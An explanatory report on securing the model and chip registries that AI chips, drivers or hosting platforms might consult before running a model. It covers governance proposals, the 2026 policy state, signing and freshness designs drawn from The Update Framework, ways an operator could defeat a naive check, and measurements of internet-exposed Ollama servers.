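# Securing the registries that AI chips or platforms would consult before running a model

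## What are these registries, and how would a check before running a model work?

A compute registry is a central record of AI chips' identities, owners, locations or licences. A model registry is a central record of AI models and their status, such as reported, approved or withdrawn. Several proposals for governing AI would connect one or both registries to the machines that run the models. In a registry check, a chip, its driver (the software through which a computer controls the chip) or a hosting platform would consult the registry before running a model, and would run it only if the answer permitted it.

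Once a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, are published, a government cannot recall them, but it might keep some control over the chips that run the model. Developers of open-weight models publish their weights for download, and anyone with a copy can run the model where its developer can't monitor it. Running a large model at a useful speed still takes specialised processors, mainly graphics processing units (GPUs), and a single American company, Nvidia, sells most of them.

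Discussions of these registries tend to mix up records of the models developers report, records of who owns which chip, and permissions that can halt a computation. A country could keep complete records of models and chips that no machine ever consults. Most of the security problems begin when a machine's behaviour depends on what the record contains.

### Registries of models

The simplest kind of model registry requires developers to file information about their models. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that national governments require developers of frontier models, the most capable general systems, to file an entry before releasing a model to the public. The entry would give the model's size, the computing power and data used to train it, a high-level description of its architecture, the security standards that protect it, and the results of any evaluations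 the developer had run. Developers would confirm or update the entry twice a year. The threshold for inclusion would be set just above the models that existed in September 2024, and it would be based on size, computing power and training data because tests of what a model can do were not yet reliable enough to use.

McKernon and colleagues deliberately leave licensing out of their registry, arguing that safety evaluation, laboratory security and incident reporting are too immature for a regulator to turn them into conditions of sale. An entry therefore means only that a developer has reported a model, not that anyone has judged it safe. They expect governments to build on the registry later, for example with licences, tiered access or mandatory off-switches for models above some level of capability.

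The proposal comes closest to a registry check in its enforcement. It would rely mainly on closing the market to unregistered models, with fines for developers as a secondary measure. Businesses that use a model would have to verify that its developer has registered it. McKernon and colleagues compare this to how banks must identify their customers and American pharmacies must verify that a prescription comes from a licensed practitioner. Most of the registry would stay confidential, but anyone could look up whether a model was in it. Each model would have a unique identifier, and its developer would receive a digital certificate to display, much like a website's. McKernon and colleagues add that such marks must be hard to counterfeit, but leave the method to later work.

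All of this is addressed to people and firms, and software would have more trouble applying it. The duty to register covers only models above the threshold, so a missing entry could mean either that the developer broke the law or that the model was too small to need registering. A purchasing department can find out which, but a software driver that looks up a model's name and finds nothing cannot, unless the registry also records exemptions or the driver can measure the model itself.

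The registries that McKernon and colleagues found in 2024 were more limited than the one they propose. New York City listed the algorithmic tools its own agencies used. China required providers of certain recommendation and content-generating algorithms to file basic details within ten days of publication. The European Union's AI Act set up a registry of high-risk systems that was mainly a contact directory. A 2023 American executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. None of these controls whether a computer runs a model, and McKernon and colleagues describe them as sources of information for officials and the public.

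### Registries of chips

A compute registry would track AI chips from the factory onward. An essay in the magazine Asterisk, written in a personal capacity by an employee of the AI developer Anthropic, describes the simplest version. Fewer than two dozen facilities in the world can produce advanced AI chips, and manufacturers already mark each chip with a unique number that is relatively hard to remove. The registry would list each chip's number and owner, record every transfer, and keep track of damaged and retired chips. Similar records exist for fissile material, company shares and cars. According to the essay, a government agency would most likely keep the registry, but an international agency, an industry association or an independent watchdog could also do it.

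Knowing who owns chips doesn't show how they are used. A company with 20,000 chips may be training one very large model or running hundreds of small projects. The essay therefore proposes that owners of large numbers of chips register each major training run in advance, stating what they plan to train and which safety tests they will run. To verify these statements, it suggests a method from the researcher Yonadav Shavit, in which chips occasionally save snapshots of their work for a regulator to compare with the declared run. Under the proposal, a run that breaks the rules could lead to fines, criminal penalties, confiscation or an order to stop, ideally within weeks or months. A registry check, by contrast, would act in seconds, before the computation starts.

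Governments that distrust each other would need much the same record. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose locating every AI chip at some starting point, either by watching fabrication plants or through declarations and inspections, and then continuing to monitor it. They prefer following chips to searching for secret data centres, because the supply chain is narrow and distributed training lets many small sites act as one. If a chip never enters the record, because it was smuggled or left the factory before the scheme began, no later step that relies on the record can detect it.

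### Checks that can stop a computation

Proposals for making machines comply with a registry are less detailed than proposals for the records themselves. Two of the compliance proposals are internet forum posts, and they differ in what they would approve.

*One implementation of regulatory GPU restrictions*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a check that approves the chip. Nvidia already uses the licence terms on its drivers to steer data-centre customers towards its more expensive products. The proposal would add hardware authentication, so that a chip runs only drivers with a valid signature. The manufacturer would then modify its AI products to stop working unless they periodically received a "green light" from a regulator. The regulator would keep sending the signal as long as the owner could show an unbroken chain of custody for the hardware and let inspectors in, and would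 stop if the owner refused an audit. Cloud companies would have to identify customers who rent more than a set amount of computing power.

A green light doesn't show which model a chip is running. Under the post's proposal, inspectors would check that. They would have access to the machines on demand and would compare what they found with what the company had declared about its models, data and intended customers. The post proposes spending little effort on small owners, on the grounds that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips pose far less risk than 140,000.

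The post also concedes that it offers no defence against an extremely capable adversary, because the adversary has the hardware and "no amount of obfuscation can protect you forever". The check is meant for large companies in law-abiding countries. It would make it impossible for them to violate the rules by accident and would make the regulator's intent clear. Scher and Thiergart plan for well-resourced states that are trying to cheat, and they judge that the vast majority of the verification methods they survey need years of research and development before they could be used. How much security a registry check needs depends heavily on which of these adversaries it must withstand, and proposals do not always specify one.

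Readers of the 2023 post objected that a chip that must contact a regulator cannot work in an air-gapped system, which its owner keeps off all outside networks because it handles classified or otherwise sensitive data. They also objected that whoever controls approval could shut down every large installation, including those that run critical infrastructure. One commenter compared the scheme with the Clipper chip, the American government's unsuccessful attempt in the 1990s to put encryption hardware with official access into telephones.

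The air-gap objection has a good technical answer. The author replied that the driver doesn't have to send any messages because it only needs a token, which someone can carry into the isolated network. Another reader described such a token as a signed licence file with an expiry date. This doesn't resolve the kill-switch objection, because a regulator could still disable the chips by refusing to issue new tokens, though the chips would keep working until the last token expired. The author answered that American authorities would control hardware sold to American entities and other countries could set up their own agencies, which determines who would control the kill switch but doesn't remove it.

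The other post, *What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?* (2026), proposes certifying models. It responds to open-weight models that by then were not far behind the best closed ones. A company that runs a model on its own servers can screen requests and watch for misuse, but it can't do this when people download the weights and run the model themselves. A GPU would therefore not load a model's tensors, the blocks of numbers that make up its weights, unless the model came with a certificate of compliance with some safety standard.

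The post compares this check to the way web browsers require a certificate before they treat a connection as secure. The mechanics are similar, but the checks differ in two ways. First, a web certificate shows only that a certain key belongs to a certain domain name, which an issuer can test automatically in seconds. Many fraudulent sites have valid certificates. The claim that a model is safe is much broader. Second, people who browse the web have no reason to disable the certificate check, because it protects them, whereas the operator of a GPU may be the person the check is meant to stop.

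Most of the post consists of unresolved questions, including who would issue the certificates and how anyone would establish that a model is safe. It calls the second a core open problem. It suggests checking whether a model has been altered instead, by assuming that laboratories release models with reasonable safeguards, certifying those originals, and refusing compute to altered versions. This would be far easier to automate, but it would also block the harmless modified models that researchers and hobbyists make every day. The post therefore suggests limiting the requirement to dangerously powerful models, such as those that reach ASL-3, a level in Anthropic's safety policy at which stricter safeguards apply. Somebody would still have to evaluate a model's capabilities before the check could run.

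The post proposes putting the check in CUDA, Nvidia's closed software layer for programming its GPUs. New chips tend to need recent versions of CUDA, so the check would spread as owners upgraded, while clusters of older chips would escape it but run less efficiently. A commenter wanted the check built into the chip itself, as in Apple's processors, which reject software Apple has not signed, but relayed an expert's warning that Nvidia's comparable security features have probably had little testing. Because CUDA is closed, the author built a prototype on SEV-SNP, an isolation feature of AMD's server processors, instead. The author considers the commercial obstacle larger than the technical one, because Nvidia has little reason to limit what its customers can run.

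The two approvals could be combined in a licensed chip that loads only approved models. Licensing the chip alone would not stop a lawful owner from running a dangerous model, and smuggled chips could still run permitted models if only the models needed approval.

### What operates at the end of 2026

These proposals and the news and legal coverage of chip controls in late 2026 cited below don't describe any registry, in use or on trial, that a chip, driver or platform consults before running an AI model. One could still exist, because a small or private pilot might not appear in these sources.

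Nvidia has the nearest thing to a working chip record. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, its Fleet Intelligence tool, introduced in 2025, covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, by Nvidia's own count. Nvidia has said that it will require some overseas cloud providers to use the tool, which verifies which chips they hold and where, so that the US Commerce Department can audit them. Nothing in the article suggests that a chip stops working if it drops out of the record.

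American law is moving towards the same sort of record. The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a mechanism for detecting diversion to forbidden destinations. The text that a House committee passed in March 2026 counts "periodic on-site audits or inventories" as such a mechanism (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*), so manual checks could satisfy the requirement as well as hardware could. In December 2026, the last lawmaker whose consent the bill needed agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*), but Congress had not yet passed the defence bill.

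The Chip Security Act would help officials find chips but give them no way to switch one off, as Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) points out. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy group's defence of the bill, maintains that the bill forbids kill switches. But the clause it quotes, from an earlier version of the text, only rules out reading the Act as requiring features that hinder a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", so a manufacturer could still add one.

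So far, a run-time check has only been announced. Representative Bill Foster of Illinois intends to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require advanced GPUs to have an operating licence and verify it before connecting, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an interview in MIT Technology Review. Foster suggested a similar idea in May 2025, which Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025) described as technically more complex than verifying a chip's location.

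Licences for chips exist as legal requirements. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes a rule that the Commerce Department's export-control bureau released on 16 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. The requirement can also apply to chips already installed if the data centre later begins to serve such customers. To show that they had no such knowledge, exporters must gather records of how the data centre vets its customers. The exporter or owner faces penalties for ignoring the licence requirement, but the chips run the same without a licence.

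### The cryptographic parts

Every serious design for a registry check uses the same few tools, most of which already protect web browsing and software updates.

A digest is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. The widely used SHA-256 turns any input, whether one word or a model of several hundred gigabytes, into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same input always gives the same digest, and even the smallest change gives an unrelated one. For example, the digest of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody has found two different inputs with the same SHA-256 digest, so a registry can use a digest to identify an exact file, although the digest doesn't show what the file does.

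A digital signature shows who issued a message and that nobody has altered it since. The signer creates two linked numbers, a private key *sk* that stays secret and a public key *pk* that anyone may have. The signer uses the private key to compute a signature for a message *m*, *s* = Sign(*sk*, *m*). Anyone with the public key can then compute Verify(*pk*, *m*, *s*), which returns true only if *s* was made from that message with the matching private key. The licence file in the discussion of *One implementation of regulatory GPU restrictions* works this way. The message consists of a chip's hardware number and the licence's validity period. The regulator signs it with the private key, and the chip can verify the signature using only the public key, without contacting the regulator. If someone copies the file to another chip or changes the expiry date, verification fails.

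The chip can use a certificate to check that a public key really is the regulator's. A certificate is a signed statement, usually with an expiry date, that a particular public key belongs to a particular name. A certificate authority issues it and signs it with its own key, which another authority may have certified in turn. Writers on AI governance also use "certificate" more loosely, for any signed statement. For example, the "safety certificate" in the GPU proposal would tie a model's digest to a status such as "approved", and the model would not need a key of its own.

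A chain of certificates ends at a trust anchor, a public key that the device accepts without further proof because the manufacturer built it in. Browsers and operating systems come with a list of trust anchors. A chip can hold one in its silicon, where an operator would have great difficulty replacing it. The manufacturer would have the same difficulty, which is a problem if the matching private key leaks, because the thief can then sign statements that every such chip accepts.

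A valid signature does not show that a message is new, so the device sends a nonce with its question, a number it picks at random for that request. The registry includes the nonce in its answer before signing. The device then verifies the signature and checks that the nonce matches the one it sent. If someone replays an answer recorded last month, the signature will still be valid but the nonce will not match, so the device can reject it.

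Attestation combines all of these to let hardware prove something about itself. The chip receives a private key during manufacture, and the maker issues a certificate for the matching public key. When the chip starts, it computes digests of its firmware and the software it loads. To check the chip's condition, a remote party sends a nonce, and the chip returns the nonce and the digests, signed with its private key. The remote party then follows the certificate back to the maker's trust anchor and compares the digests with those of software it considers acceptable. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes how attestation can be used to track chips. A server at a known place sends a signal to a chip, and the chip responds with its authenticated identity. Attestation depends on the private key staying inside the chip. Scher and Thiergart note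 that an attacker who extracted the key could fake the chip's location. The attacker could also use the key to fake the chip's identity and software.

### A naive check, and how it can fail

Suppose a regulator keeps a table of model names and their statuses on a web server, and a chip maker ships a driver with the server's address written into it. When an operator in a data centre starts a model, the software that serves it reads the model's name, "Atlas 2", from a configuration file and passes it to the driver. The driver sends the name to the server, which finds the matching row and returns one word, "allowed". The driver then copies the model's weights into the chip's memory, and the model begins to run. If the server had returned "denied", the driver would have stopped with an error message.

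A competent programmer could build this in a week without any of the tools above. It would work as long as every party was honest and every machine was running, but it can fail in at least seven ways.

1. A false server may send the reply. The driver knows an address, but whoever runs the local network decides where traffic for that address goes, and in a data centre that is usually the operator. The driver has no means of distinguishing the regulator's "allowed" from anybody else's. A signature that the driver verifies against a trust anchor would supply one.

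2. The answer may be an old one. If the regulator withdraws its approval of Atlas 2 in June, a copy of the reply from March still reads "allowed". The word carries no date or nonce, and it does not even mention the model, so a reply about a harmless model would serve equally well for a forbidden one.

3. The asker may be false. The server cannot tell a licensed chip from a program on a laptop that imitates one, and therefore cannot give different answers to different owners or count how many chips run a model. Honest requests cause trouble of another kind, because they hand the registry a running log of which company uses which model, and when.

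4. The model may carry the wrong label. "Atlas 2" is a line of text that the operator can edit, and nothing ties it to the weights that the driver goes on to load. Sending a digest of the weights would tie the two together, but then any change to the file, down to a harmless conversion to a more compact number format, produces a model that the registry has never seen.

5. The address may be dead. Servers crash, domain names lapse, agencies close or move, and the driver goes on calling the address that its makers wrote into it. It can fail open and load the model anyway, in which case cutting the network cable defeats the check. Or it can fail closed and refuse, in which case one broken server stops lawful work on every chip that depends on it.

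6. Someone may skip the check. The driver is a program on the operator's own machine, and an older version or an altered copy may not contain the step at all. Hardware that accepts only signed drivers makes this harder. The author of the 2023 post, who recommends such hardware, expects it to make circumvention annoying rather than impossible.

7. The registry itself may be corrupt. An intruder, a bribed official or a clerk's mistake can change a row in the table, and a thief with the signing key can issue approvals without touching the table. Every chip then carries out the wrong instruction correctly, with valid signatures and fresh nonces throughout.

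Some of these faults let a forbidden model run and others block a permitted one, so fixing one kind can make the other worse. For example, if approvals expire after an hour, an outdated approval soon stops working, but an outage of more than an hour halts every chip that refuses to run models it can't check. If approvals last a year, chips can keep running through almost any outage, but a model may also keep running for months after the regulator withdraws it.

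## How can a device know that an answer is genuine and current?

The driver in the example above cannot check who sent the word "allowed", or when. Websites solve part of this problem with Transport Layer Security (TLS), the encryption behind the padlock in a browser's address bar. *Security Considerations Guidelines* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003) divides communication security into confidentiality, data integrity and authentication of the other party. TLS provides all three, so nobody on the network can read the traffic or alter it unnoticed, and the server proves its name with a certificate.

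But TLS protects an answer only between the two ends of the connection, and in the example one of those ends is the driver, which the operator controls. A chip that gets "allowed" from the driver has to trust that the driver passed on what the registry sent. The driver also can't save the answer and later prove that it came from the registry.

If the registry signs the answer itself, the chip can detect and reject an altered answer, whoever delivers it. The driver can store the signed answer, a mirror (a server that holds copies) can distribute it, or an untrusted courier can carry it into a data centre on a physical drive, which is how Scher and Thiergart would deliver licences to chips without an internet connection. The Update Framework (TUF), an open specification for securing software updates, requires this kind of protection to hold even where TLS is unavailable, and it treats contact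 with the wrong mirror as a minor risk. A registry would still need TLS for privacy, because signing does not encrypt messages and the requests show which company is running which model.

A signature alone doesn't make an answer current, though, or tie it to a particular question.

### Tying the answer to the question

In a sound exchange, the chip picks a random nonce *n*, reads its own identity *c*, computes the digest *d* of the model it is about to load, and sends the request

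*q* = (*n*, *c*, *d*).

The registry looks up the chip and the model and composes an answer that repeats all three values and adds three of its own: the decision *r*, the version *v* of the policy it applied, and an expiry *e*. It signs the whole answer at once:

*a* = (*n*, *c*, *d*, *r*, *v*, *e*), *s* = Sign(*sk*, *a*).

Each field in the answer guards against a different deception. The chip runs the model only if Verify(*pk*, *a*, *s*) returns true, the first three values match its request, the version number *v* is at least as high as any it has accepted before, the expiry time *e* has not passed, and *r* is "allowed".

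Without the nonce, an operator could reuse any earlier approval for the same chip and model until it expired. The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), which programs use to check whether a certificate authority has revoked a certificate, has the same problem. Sharma (2024) explains in *Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) Nonce Extension* that a copy of an unexpired "good" answer can make a certificate look valid after the authority has revoked it. The nonce must also be long and unpredictable. According to the previous edition of that Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) standard, an attacker who can guess future nonces can collect the answers in advance. With a one-byte nonce, 256 stored answers would cover every possible value. The current edition sets a minimum of 32 bytes for requesters.

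OCSP servers may leave the nonce out of an answer even when the request contained one, so an attacker can intercept the request and reply with an old answer that has no nonce. Sharma recommends giving answers short lifetimes to limit the damage. A new registry could avoid this problem by having chips reject every answer that lacks the nonce they sent.

If the signed answer didn't name the chip, someone could submit an unlicensed chip's nonce under the name of a licensed chip, and the registry would return an approval with a matching nonce. If the answer names the licensed chip, the unlicensed one can detect that the approval is for a different chip. The licence format in Petrie (2024), *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, includes a device number for a similar reason, since a single licence could otherwise serve thousands of chips. Petrie's licence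 has no field for a model, because it licenses only the chip.

The digest prevents the same substitution with models, where an operator asks about a harmless model and uses the approval to run a forbidden one. Some deployed systems also bind answers only weakly to questions. The next section examines one of them, SecureDNA, which screens DNA-synthesis orders.

The decision field lets a chip distinguish a refusal from a broken server, which it could not do if the registry answered only when it approved. OCSP has three signed statuses, "good", "revoked" and "unknown", and a model registry would need something like "unknown" for models too small for anyone to have registered. OCSP does not sign error codes such as "try later", so anyone on the network path can forge one. A forged error does little harm if the chip treats unsigned errors as no answer and fails closed, but if the chip fails open,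 the error has the same effect as an approval.

The policy version is needed because a new signature can cover old data. A registry server that missed last week's update will sign today's nonce and still approve a model that the regulator has withdrawn. The IETF's general design for attestation, *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (2023), notes that a nonce shows only that the message was signed after the nonce was created, and that the values in the message may be much older. A chip can use the version number to detect the outdated server only if it has already seen a higher number, so a chip fresh from the factory can't detect it.

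Without an expiry date, one genuine approval would last forever, because the chip would never have to consult the registry again. The chip also has to check the expiry date while the model is running, because commercial services can keep a model loaded for weeks, and a check made only at loading would miss any withdrawal during that time.

Finally, the registry must sign all the fields of an answer together. If it signed each one separately, an operator could take the nonce from today's refusal and attach it to "allowed" from last month's approval, and every signature would still be valid.

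Even the complete exchange leaves a short gap, because the regulator may withdraw a model a second after the registry signs its approval. The IETF accepts in its attestation design that this can always happen, and aims only to keep the gap short enough for the recipient to tolerate.

### Old lists with genuine signatures

An answer with a nonce is valid for only one request from one chip, so a mirror can't reuse it. The registry therefore has to be reachable whenever a chip sends a request, and the key that signs approvals has to be on a connected server, where it is easier to steal. Alternatively, the registry can periodically sign a list of approved models that chips can download from any mirror. The signing key can then stay offline. But the registry signs the list before any chip requests it, so the list can't contain the chip's nonce, and chips need another way to check that it is current.

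An attacker can mislead a chip without forging anything, by using genuine answers that are out of date. Suppose the registry's list 41 of approved models includes Atlas 2 and list 42 drops it. In a replay, the attacker presents an old approval as if it were new. In a freeze attack, the attacker keeps supplying list 41 to a chip that already has it, so the chip never receives list 42. In a rollback, the chip has already accepted list 42 and the attacker gets it to accept list 41 again. A mix-and-match attack is possible if the registry publishes approved models and cancelled chip licences in separate lists. The attacker can then combine the newest list of models with an old list of cancellations. Both lists are genuine, but they were never current at the same time.

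Software updates have the same weaknesses, since an attacker who keeps a computer on an old version can use the security holes that the new version closes. The Update Framework, begun in late 2009, grew out of work by Justin Cappos and Justin Samuel, who found security flaws in all the popular Linux package managers, the programs that install and update software.

### How The Update Framework divides the signing

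TUF splits the signing between four roles, each with its own keys. The root role signs a file that names the valid keys for every role and the number of signatures each role needs. Devices ship with a copy of this file. The root role can also replace its own keys, which matters most for devices that stay in use longer than those keys. The targets role signs the digests and sizes of the files that devices may install. In a model registry, its file would be the list of approved models. The targets role can delegate part of this work, as an international registry might to national regulators, so there may be many such lists.

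The snapshot role signs a file containing the current version number of every list. The timestamp role signs a very short file containing the version and digest of the current snapshot, and an automated process re-signs it frequently.

A device reads these files in the order root, timestamp, snapshot, targets. At each step it verifies the signatures, compares the version number with the one it has stored, and checks the expiry date. If an attacker offers an old list, a device that has already accepted a newer one rejects it because its version number is lower. If the device has not accepted a newer one, the attacker also needs a matching old timestamp file, and timestamp files expire quickly. The attacker can't combine lists from different dates, because the snapshot specifies which versions belong together. Once a snapshot has included a list, the device rejects any later snapshot that omits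 it.

The division also limits what a thief can do with a stolen key. The timestamp key has to be online because a machine uses it constantly, but it can't be used to approve anything. Someone who stole it could keep signing timestamps for an old snapshot to prolong a freeze, but only until that snapshot expired. TUF forbids online keys for any role that devices ultimately trust to say which files they may install. A registry that signs each approval live breaks this rule, and whoever steals its key can approve any model.

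A registry could combine the two designs. An online server would sign the chip's nonce together with the digest of the current snapshot, while the approvals would stay in lists signed offline. The signature would prove to the chip that the snapshot was current. A thief with the online key could hide the withdrawal of an approval for a while but could not approve a forbidden model.

Frequent signing is unpopular with some of the people who maintain it. *Why does it need to be so TUF?*, a post by the software-signing project Sigstore, calls these regular "heartbeats" by far the most controversial part of the framework, because they address a fairly narrow threat. That complaint is reasonable for ordinary software but weaker for a model registry, where being able to withdraw approval is one of the regulator's main aims, and an operator who wants to keep running a withdrawn model has a reason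 to block notice of the withdrawal.

The heartbeats can also stop by accident. In June 2026 a user of Joomla, a website-building program that uses TUF for its updates, reported that an update had failed because the timestamp file on the server had expired that morning. Three days later the user wrote that the problem had gone. Joomla sites could keep running their existing version in the meantime, but chips that need a current timestamp to run a model would have stopped running models.

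### Where AI chips differ from ordinary computers

TUF is designed to protect against an attacker who can answer a device's requests, either from somewhere on the network or by taking over a mirror. In that scenario, the device's owner is the victim and wants the updates to arrive. In a registry check, the owner may be an attacker who controls the network, the power supply and the building.

TUF guarantees that a device will notice when its updates are blocked, but not that they will arrive, because anyone who controls the traffic can block them. It leaves the response to the software that uses it. An ordinary updater can report the error and leave the installed version running, but a chip that did the same would be failing open, because it would keep running models on an old answer. TUF has no rule for how long a chip may rely on its last good answer, so someone has to set that limit.

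To protect against rollback, a device must remember the highest version it has accepted. Under TUF, devices are supposed to write this version number to permanent storage, but an owner with physical access may be able to restore the storage to an earlier state. *Rollbaccine* (2025), a paper on defending secure computing environments against such rollbacks, notes that attackers can use them to get around limits on password attempts or to reopen security holes that a patch had closed. Signing the stored record doesn't prevent rollback, because the older record also has a valid signature.

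Chips can keep a more reliable memory in fuses, which they can burn but not restore. However, Petrie estimates that an existing AI chip might have only tens or hundreds of unused fuse bits. If a chip burned one bit for each new version of the list, 100 bits would cover less than two years of weekly lists. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a later design, for new chips, that reserves 2,000 bits for daily licences over five years. A registry could make the bits last longer by having chips burn one only when a model is withdrawn.

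Fuses also conflict with one of TUF's recovery methods. In a fast-forward attack, someone who briefly controls the signing keys issues a file with an enormous version number, and devices then reject every genuine file as a rollback. When the root role replaces the stolen keys, devices delete the stored files and start counting again. A chip that had recorded the false number in fuses could not reset its count, so it would need to limit how far the count can rise at one time.

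The most serious difference is that a data-centre operator could deliberately set a device's clock back to make an expired approval look valid again, whereas a wrong clock on an ordinary computer is usually a fault. A device using TUF detects a freeze by comparing an expiry date with the time on its own clock, and TUF's specification still lists support for "bogus clocks" as an open question. Some chips run sensitive code in a trusted execution environment, an area that the rest of the machine cannot read or alter. According to the IETF's attestation design, many of these environments only have access to a clock outside the protected area, which the code inside can't trust.

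A chip can do without the date if it can measure how much time has passed. The registry gives each answer a lifetime *L*, such as 24 hours, instead of an expiry date. The chip notes the reading of its internal counter when it sends the nonce, *t*₀, and accepts the answer only while the current reading *t* satisfies

*t* − *t*₀ < *L*.

The count has to start when the chip sends the nonce. If it started when the answer arrived, an operator could hold an answer back for a month and keep using it a month too long. A counter that stops when the power goes off can't be trusted afterwards, so the chip has to send a new nonce each time it starts. Petrie's 2025 design applies the same rule to chip licences, which allow a number of operations instead of a period of time. The allowance is zero at every start, and the chip needs a new licence for a new nonce.

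A central server could also broadcast the time in signed ticks. *Epoch Markers*, an IETF draft (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026), defines several kinds of tick, including a counter that can only go up, where each device records the highest value it has accepted. Ticks suit signed lists because one tick serves every chip and nobody has to send a nonce. However, the IETF's attestation design warns that anyone who can drop the ticks can keep a device on an old one, and that numbering the ticks does not prevent someone from delaying them. A data-centre operator can both drop and delay ticks, so a chip that relies on them would need a limit on how much work it may do before the next one arrives.

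### A model withdrawn on a Monday

Suppose a regulator withdraws Atlas 2 at noon on Monday 1 March 2027, and a chip obtained its last approval at 11:50. The chip has a reliable clock, fails closed, and requests a new approval halfway through the lifetime of the old one. The table shows what happens under four approval lifetimes. The last column gives the longest registry outage that a chip is certain to survive, whenever the outage begins.

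| Lifetime of an approval | Chip learns of the withdrawal | Chip stops if its operator blocks the news | Outage it can survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Monday 1 March, 12:20 | Monday 1 March, 12:50 | 30 minutes |
| 1 day | Monday 1 March, 23:50 | Tuesday 2 March, 11:50 | 12 hours |
| 7 days | Thursday 4 March, 23:50 | Monday 8 March, 11:50 | 3½ days |
| 30 days | Tuesday 16 March, 11:50 | Wednesday 31 March, 11:50 | 15 days |

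Petrie suggests that chip licences last for days, to allow time to restore a broken connection or bring new licences in by another route. If licences last seven days, an uncooperative operator could run Atlas 2 for almost a week after its withdrawal. That may be tolerable if the developer only missed a filing deadline, but it is a long time if the model turns out to help people make weapons. The regulator can't change the lifetime after it learns which case it faces, because the approvals are already on the chips.

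The dates in the table also depend on the chip's memory and clock. Suppose approvals come from signed lists and each timestamp file lasts a day. On Monday afternoon the operator offers the chip list 41, which still includes Atlas 2, with that morning's timestamp. The chip refuses list 41 if it has already accepted list 42; otherwise it accepts list 41 until 11:50 on Tuesday. If the operator can set the clock back to Monday morning every day, the chip keeps accepting list 41 indefinitely. If the chip instead sent a nonce at 11:50 on Monday and has counted the hours since, it stops accepting the list on Tuesday whatever date the operator sets.

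## How can the registry know who is asking, and learn no more than it needs?

A signed answer lets a chip verify the registry, but the registry still can't verify the chip, because any program can write a licensed chip's number into a request. The registry could demand proof of identity every time, but it would then have a record of which company runs which model, and when. The amount of proof it demands should depend on what the request would do.

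### Four kinds of access

People who only read public entries should not need an account. McKernon and colleagues, for example, want anyone to be able to check whether a model is in their registry. A login would only create a record of who looked up what. The registry only has to limit the number of requests so one visitor can't overload it.

A chip or hosting platform should prove its identity whenever the registry's decision depends on who is asking, as it does with chip licences. The standard method is mutual TLS, in which both the client and the server present certificates. The client then signs a digest of the messages exchanged so far, which include the server's certificate and random numbers from both sides, so the signature is useless on a connection to any other server. This shows that the client holds a particular key, but showing that the key is inside a particular chip requires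 attestation. These keys will be in thousands of data centres that the registry doesn't control, so they should only allow their holders to ask for decisions.

Several groups need to write entries. Chip makers add new chips, owners record sales, developers file models, and the regulator changes a model's status. Each group should be able to change only certain fields of certain entries. For example, the developer of Atlas 2 may need to correct the model's description but must not be able to mark the model as approved.

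Administrators create accounts, install software and restore backups, and on many systems this lets them get around all the other rules. Few people should have this access, and it should not be reachable from the public internet. Administrators also shouldn't hold the keys that sign approvals. If the registry signs its lists offline, as in The Update Framework, every chip will reject a list that an administrator has altered on the server.

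### AI servers that ask for no login

Many programs for running and storing AI models don't separate these kinds of access, and some have no login at all. The best-measured example is Ollama, a free program for running open-weight models on one's own hardware. It takes commands over a network connection and has no built-in login. An ordinary installation accepts commands only from the same computer, but the standard instructions for running Ollama in Docker, a popular system for packaging software, open it to other machines. Many tutorials also tell users to remove the restriction so they can reach the model from elsewhere.

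In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned the public internet daily from 14 February 2025 to 13 February 2026 and counted the addresses where anyone could get a list of an Ollama server's models. They found 10,473 on the first day and 16,059 on the last, with a peak of 16,821 in April 2025. LeakIX, a service that searches the internet for exposed systems, gives a similar figure of 12,269 for February 2026 in *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026).

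Some published totals are much larger because they cover many months. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports 175,108 different Ollama hosts over 293 days, but about 23,000 of them produced most of the activity. Xu and colleagues counted 152,137 addresses over the whole year, 26.4% of which appeared on only one day. The daily figures are a better guide to how many servers are open at once.

Hou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, tested which commands a stranger could use by sending requests without logging in to a sample of 384 Ollama servers. About 75% responded to the command that lists the server's models, 54% to the one that uploads a model from the server to another location, and 28% to the one that deletes a model. On many servers, then, a stranger who could list the models could apparently also copy or delete them. The exact rates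 are doubtful, though, because only 2% of the sample responded to a request for Ollama's version number, whereas Xu and colleagues obtained a readable version from 87% to 99% of open servers each day.

Users have been asking Ollama's maintainers for a login since October 2023. According to LeakIX, the maintainers have turned down working code for one and advise users to put a proxy, a separate program that can check passwords, in front of Ollama. LeakIX accepts that this works but argues that the 12,269 open servers show how often people don't do it. A registry's software should therefore have a login built in and turned on by default, including in the copies that regional offices and testers install.

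Later repairs are a poor substitute, because they reach few of the servers that need them. Xu and colleagues followed five security holes in Ollama. For each hole, at most 2.9% of the addresses running a vulnerable version at the start of the study had upgraded by the end. The overall share of vulnerable servers fell for most of the holes, but mainly because old servers disappeared and new ones arrived with newer software. The programs that consult a registry could go out of date in the same way, unless the registry refuses requests from old versions after a set date.

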